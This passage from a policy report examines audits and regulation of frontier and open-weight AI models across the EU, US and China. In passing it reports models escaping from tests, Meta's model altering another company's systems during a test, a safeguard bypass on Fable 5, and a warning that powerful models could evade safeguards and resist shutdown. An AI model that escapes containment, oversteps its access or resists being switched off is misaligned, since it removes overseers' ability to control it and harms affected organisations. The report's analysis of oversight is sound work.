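An auditor needs the policy in force at the time, the full list of tests, the raw records, the incident log and private conversations with staff. The auditor then repeats some of the tests and publishes a conclusion, leaving out details that would help attackers. Readers cannot see those details, but they at least know that someone outside the company has seen them.

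The auditor does not need to repeat every test. Suppose a company reports 100 test results and has falsified five of them, and repeating a test always exposes a false result. An auditor who repeats 20 tests chosen at random has about a 68% chance of catching at least one. With 50 tests, the chance is about 97%. If the company does not know which tests the auditor will choose, even a small sample makes falsification risky. Sampling is less effective at finding results the company left out, so the auditor needs the full list and a way for employees to point out what is missing from it.

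For an open-weight model, the auditor has to finish before publication. An easy further check is to compare the digital fingerprints of the file the company tested and the file it uploads. Otherwise, a company could test a cautious version and publish a different one, by mistake or on purpose.

An audit does not by itself change who decides whether to release a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objects that OpenAI was "grading its own homework" on GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that every frontier developer makes the final decision about its own releases. An auditor can fix the first problem, but the second remains unless a regulator, customer or insurer refuses to proceed after a bad report. In June 2026 Google called for audits of frontier models under government oversight, which would make an unfavourable finding more likely to have consequences.

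### Who can be independent?

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. It provides the best evidence that auditors are too lenient when the companies they check pay them, and that governments can correct this. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher.

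The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than a model's ability to help with an attack, and two honest auditors may disagree about a model.

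Researchers can depend on a developer even if it doesn't pay them. A non-profit may need the company's permission to test its next model, and university researchers may hope for a job there. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes well-known economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies in 2026. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in those subjects. In October 2025, one of the Transparency Index's authors took a job at Google, which the index scores. The team disclosed this in the paper and says that the scores were already final and that he had no further part in the project. That is a reasonable way to handle one departure, but a small profession in which many people expect to join the companies they examine needs stronger rules, such as a waiting period.

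Government institutes avoid most of these pressures, since they do not depend on fees and may be able to insist on access. But a government may want its national companies to beat foreign competitors, or may prefer to keep a weakness it discovers secret so that its spies can use it. An institute that assesses only foreign models, or publishes only the results that suit its government, will not persuade other countries.

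Auditors also need to be competent. Irregular was an outside specialist, yet it misconfigured the test in which Meta's model altered another company's systems. Someone therefore needs to check auditors' work too, as the researchers did in Gujarat by measuring the same chimneys a second time.

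## Which rules apply today, and do they reach models published abroad?

The European Union, the United States and China generally do not require developers to get official approval before publishing a model's weights. As of early December 2026, the EU and California require the largest developers to assess severe risks and document what they find. The American federal government relies mainly on voluntary promises, and China has started to register exports of its most advanced models.

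Model weights can be copied to another country in minutes, so a rule's reach depends on whom it binds. A government can regulate the developer, the market where people use the model, or the companies that host and sell it. Regulating the developer of a model published abroad often fails because the developer has no staff or property in the regulating country.

### What the EU requires before release

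The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover any company that places one on the EU market, wherever it is based. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, uploading weights to a public site for download can count as placing a model on the market. Moonshot can therefore have the same duties as a developer in Paris.

Every such developer must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model presents systemic risk, the developer must also test it, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing the model.

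If training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that it has the high-impact capabilities that trigger these extra duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, but can try to show that the model does not present systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure as presenting systemic risk.

A common estimate of the computation used in training is

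C ≈ 6 × A × D

where A is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Suppose a Chinese developer builds a model with 2.4 trillion weights that uses 100 billion of them for each token, and trains it on 30 trillion tokens. The training takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold.

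Training becomes more efficient every year, so a capable model can stay below the threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, took less than half the threshold number of operations. Unless the Commission designates such a model, its developer avoids the extra duties.

A developer that publishes weights under a free and open-source licence can skip the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model. If it is outside the EU, it also need not appoint a representative there. The guidelines limit this exemption to models that anyone may use, change and share without paying, so a licence that bars commercial use does not qualify. The exemption ends when a model presents systemic risk, so on paper EU law is as strict with frontier open-weight models as with hosted ones.

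The rules are much less strict with modified copies. Under the guidelines, someone who retrains a model takes on a developer's duties only if this uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Retraining the model in the example on 300 million tokens, about as many as in the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or a hundred-thousandth of the original computation. A person who removes the safeguards this way and uploads the result has no duty under these rules to test or document it.

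The code of practice turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. A company that follows the code's safety chapter sends a report on the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, by the time of release. The company has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies may comply with the Act in other ways, and Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

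### Enforcement since August

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

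After models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it was time for developers to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted by Cornelißen, 2026, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the AI Office followed up on the incidents by asking both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

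On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had filed reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The legal duty to report incidents has therefore not yet given the regulator a complete list, even for hosted models, whose developers keep records.

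The two companies may have a legal defence. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes. A Commission official disagreed in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, arguing that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. By mid-October the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

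The power to recall a model is of little use once its weights are public. The Commission could order the developer to remove its own download page, but a foreign developer might not comply. The threat of a fine or exclusion from the EU market puts much more pressure on a company with European customers than on one that gives its weights away and earns its money elsewhere.

### The ban on AI-made intimate images

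The EU's newest prohibition took effect on 2 December. It bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office.

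The ban covers only some of the systems that could produce such images. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a company breaks the rule if it supplies a system intended for this purpose, or if its system foreseeably and repeatably produces the images "without significant technical modification" and the company lacks adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this and correct reported misuse. The law's preamble lists cleaning the training data, refusal training and output filters as examples of safeguards. Terms of use alone would probably not be enough.

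The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from its prohibitions. Regulators can apply the new test fairly easily to a service like Grok, which made the images on request. The test is harder to apply to downloadable image models because offenders fine-tune them. If fine-tuning counts as a significant technical modification, the original developer may not be responsible for the result. Otherwise, the developer needs safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and it cannot correct misuse of copies it does not control. Because the ban refers to AI systems, it may also not cover model weights until someone builds a working system around them.

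The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the day the ban took effect, it also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop "nudification" apps from spreading. Going through distributors can limit access to an app whose maker is abroad, but it does not remove a model from anyone's computer.

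### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

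Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the main duties.

SB 53 covers open-weight models because its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, but it does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A shared software flaw might meet that definition if one attack exploited it everywhere, but might not if a thousand separate attacks each caused $2 million of damage, for a total of $2 billion.

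New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes duties similar to California's on large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Both laws rely on disclosure and do not require the state to approve a release.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify models and that certified developers gain some protection from lawsuits. That would give developers a reason to accept outside checks, but could leave people harmed by a model worse off if the checks were poor. Illinois legislators have also taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

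California's SB 53 threshold of 10²⁶ operations currently excludes all released Chinese models. As of 20 October 2026, the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Thousands of Californian companies could therefore run a Chinese model without its developer having to publish a risk report under SB 53.

### Voluntary federal commitments

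The federal government has no comparable law. In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised a programme of voluntary safety reviews for advanced models, but had not published the terms by September. The programme apparently excludes open-weight models, and MacCarthy believes the exclusion covers American models as well as Chinese ones. He calls the programme voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention.

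MacCarthy uses two of Meta's models to illustrate the problem. Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a test, is a hosted model. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. If the exclusion works as he understands it, Meta could release the successor without the review that a hosted model would face, even though it could not recall the model afterwards.

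Reviewers can test an open-weight model after removing its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This addresses some people's objection that reviewing such models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy's reply to that objection, that users can also remove safeguards from hosted models by fine-tuning them, is weaker.

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists its four layers of control:

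- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

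The accord would give boards of directors information they might otherwise miss, but it creates no legal duties. The signatories, none of them Chinese, also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that legislation may eventually make sense.

In October the White House and some leading AI companies released another voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as a step towards a standard for self-regulation. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, calls it a positive step in many ways but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is still a bill in Congress, so it imposes no duties on anyone.

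### The export controls on Anthropic

The government's strongest action in 2026 was against hosted models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

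A researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might have helped people carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive had told officials about it. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Anthropic said the same method worked on models that had been on the market for months. If those older models were nearly as capable of helping attackers, the shutdown did little to reduce the risk.

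On 26 June the department allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that the government never published the order in the Federal Register, its official journal. Other developers therefore had no official text showing which ability had prompted the order or which safeguards had satisfied the department.

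Reddie also questions the legal basis. Export controls traditionally cover goods, software or technical information that crosses a border. Anthropic's weights stayed in the United States while foreign customers sent requests to the model. The government can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but it is less clear that a hosted model transfers the technology when it answers a request.

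The US government had earlier made the opposite choice about published weights. Its January 2025 rule controlled exports of some advanced hosted models' weights but excluded weights that a developer had made public, according to the LessWrong post *The open weight paradox*. The government rescinded the rule that May. Exempting weights that are already public makes sense, because requiring a licence cannot make them private again. But if the exemption also covers a developer's first publication, the rule does not apply at the only point where it could control the weights' spread.

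### How can Washington reach weights published abroad?

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. For a Chinese model, the possible chokepoints are the chips needed for training, the companies that host the model and the developer's access to American customers. Publication is not one of them, because an American licensing office has no practical control over an upload from Hangzhou.

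Limits on chip exports can hinder the training of new models, but they do nothing about models already published. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers are still short of computing power compared with American ones, which probably slows them. The limits also restrict harmless and dangerous models alike, and they become less effective as training becomes more efficient.

Hosting companies are easier to reach. MacCarthy wants the government to ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, and argues an American ban could reach Hugging Face and cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This would keep a banned model out of most ordinary businesses. He compares the ban to those on guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

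The comparison supports a ban as a way to reduce use, but a few determined attackers may be enough to cause systemic harm. Bad actors can get the files from foreign sites or from each other, so MacCarthy overstates the case when he says they would have to use a platform or cloud provider within reach of American law. He concedes that American law cannot easily reach offshore facilities and customers.

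MacCarthy proposes that every model, American or foreign, should have to meet American safety rules before companies may offer it in the United States. This would give a developer with American revenue a reason to accept tests. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A developer that only publishes free weights has less American revenue to lose.

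Restricting Chinese models could significantly harm American users. In mid-2026, these models handled about 61% of the tokens that passed through OpenRouter, according to the National Law Review. A ban on all Chinese models would disrupt thousands of products at once, whereas a rule limited to models that test above a set danger level would affect few of these users at first.

Officials have also discussed penalties that have little to do with testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", and Lawfare describes talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Bessent's complaint is partly that Chinese developers copy American ones. He has warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", which Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats as a trade argument. A penalty for copying would apply to a harmless model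 trained on an American model's answers but not to a dangerous one trained independently.

American courts may also limit how the government can restrict the release of weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether the Constitution protects weights as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections. When Americans need a licence to speak, courts generally require the government to decide quickly and give applicants prompt access to a judge. Similar rules for weights would prevent a regulator from blocking a release by never answering the application.

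### China's controls on its own models

The Chinese government can act before a Chinese developer publishes its weights, but it also wants Chinese models to spread. In July Xi Jinping restated China's commitment to open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai. Around the same time, the commerce ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) about limiting overseas transfers of weights, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*.

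Chinese AI rules had dealt mostly with public online services inside the country. In September 2026 the standards committee TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* notes that this was the first version to include an official warning that the most powerful models could get around their safeguards and resist being switched off. The framework guides developers and regulators but does not have the force of a statute.

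On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of AI tools that generate malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would require a licence for some tools that find software flaws and, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), for the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights.

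A model would need a licence if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked in the world's top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk found only four Chinese models since mid-2024 that met the size condition, including Kimi K3. Developers could avoid that condition by making a model slightly smaller. The top-ten condition is much vaguer. It covers safety and training efficiency as well as performance and usage, so a model could need a licence because it was unusually safe.

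The model from the earlier example shows how differently the three sets of rules select models.

| Rule | Main threshold | Model with 2.4 trillion weights and 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Presumed to be covered |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million for most duties | Not covered |
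| China's draft export controls | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion weights or a global top-ten rank | Covered because of its size |

Two exceptions could greatly weaken the Chinese controls for open-weight models. The controls would not cover AI technology that is already public, for example through an open-source release. For restricted technologies, the government also plans an automatic licence for open-source development, which would let a company export the technology once it registers the export, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. If the final rules keep these exceptions, the government will learn about the release of an advanced open-weight model but will not necessarily test it.

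The ministry describes automatic licensing as a measure for restricted technologies, so the ban on attack tools may be stricter. The ban could still be hard to apply to a general-purpose model that is good at hacking but was not designed as a weapon. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, because weights that are already public would be exempt.

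Under the draft, foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through an app or interface connected to its developer, but placing the same model on servers abroad would count as an export. This would give the government more control over models that leave the country as files, although the exception for open source weakens that control.

Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, even though the controls are still a proposal. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, cites the licensing of model weights to foreigners as an example of an export that must be registered. On 22 October a social media account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Comments on the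 draft closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as proposed.

The draft may be one reason Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba presented models with less hacking ability in the following weeks. According to Ding and Anderson, China's economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. DeepSeek's policy on weights was a company promise and gave the state no new power.

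China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models mainly protect Chinese companies' intellectual property, while those on hacking tools mainly protect state security. The purpose matters because officials trying to stop rivals from copying a model may look at its design, while the danger to foreign hospitals depends on the model's capabilities.

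### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In late September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments planned another exchange by November. They did not announce shared limits on which models developers may publish.

MacCarthy said in August that such talks should focus on narrow, technical dangers to both countries, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. He pointed out that the two governments already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scams while disagreeing about trade. He also thought the United States would have more influence if it tested open-weight models itself and made market access depend on the results, since it can hardly ask China to review models that it exempts at home.

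An incident channel could help both countries if it carried warnings quickly. If Chinese testers found that a newly published model could break into widely used hospital software, a warning that day would let American hospitals disconnect the software or watch it more closely. But each government may prefer to keep such a discovery secret, and a warning after publication gives defenders less time than testing the model before publication would.

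A shared pre-release test would be more useful and much harder to agree on. Each country would have to trust the other's testers, or let foreigners examine its companies' best models. The governments could start by agreeing on definitions of a few dangerous abilities and promising to notify each other before a developer publishes a model that has one. China's registration system could supply part of that information, but the American voluntary programme could not if it excludes open-weight models.

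### Gaps in the rules

| Gap | What current rules do | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | The EU and California require the largest developers to assess risks, and China requires registration of listed exports | A developer can usually publish without official approval |
| Efficient models | Compute thresholds decide which developers have the main duties in the EU and California | A capable model with cheap training can fall below them, unless the EU designates it |
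| Modified copies | EU duties pass to someone who retrains a model with about a third of the original computation | Removing safeguards takes far less |
| Foreign developers | EU law applies to models on the EU market, wherever the developer is | Fines and orders have little force against a company with no European business |
| American federal review | Developers submit models voluntarily | The programme apparently excludes open-weight models, and its terms were unpublished as of September |
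| Chinese open releases | Companies register exports of listed technologies | The draft rules promise automatic licences for open-source development |
| Many organisations failing together | The EU code tells developers to consider a model's reach, and California's law covers very large single incidents | Neither limits how many critical services may depend on one model |
| Copies already downloaded | Regulators can order a developer or host to stop supplying a model | No order can retrieve every copy |
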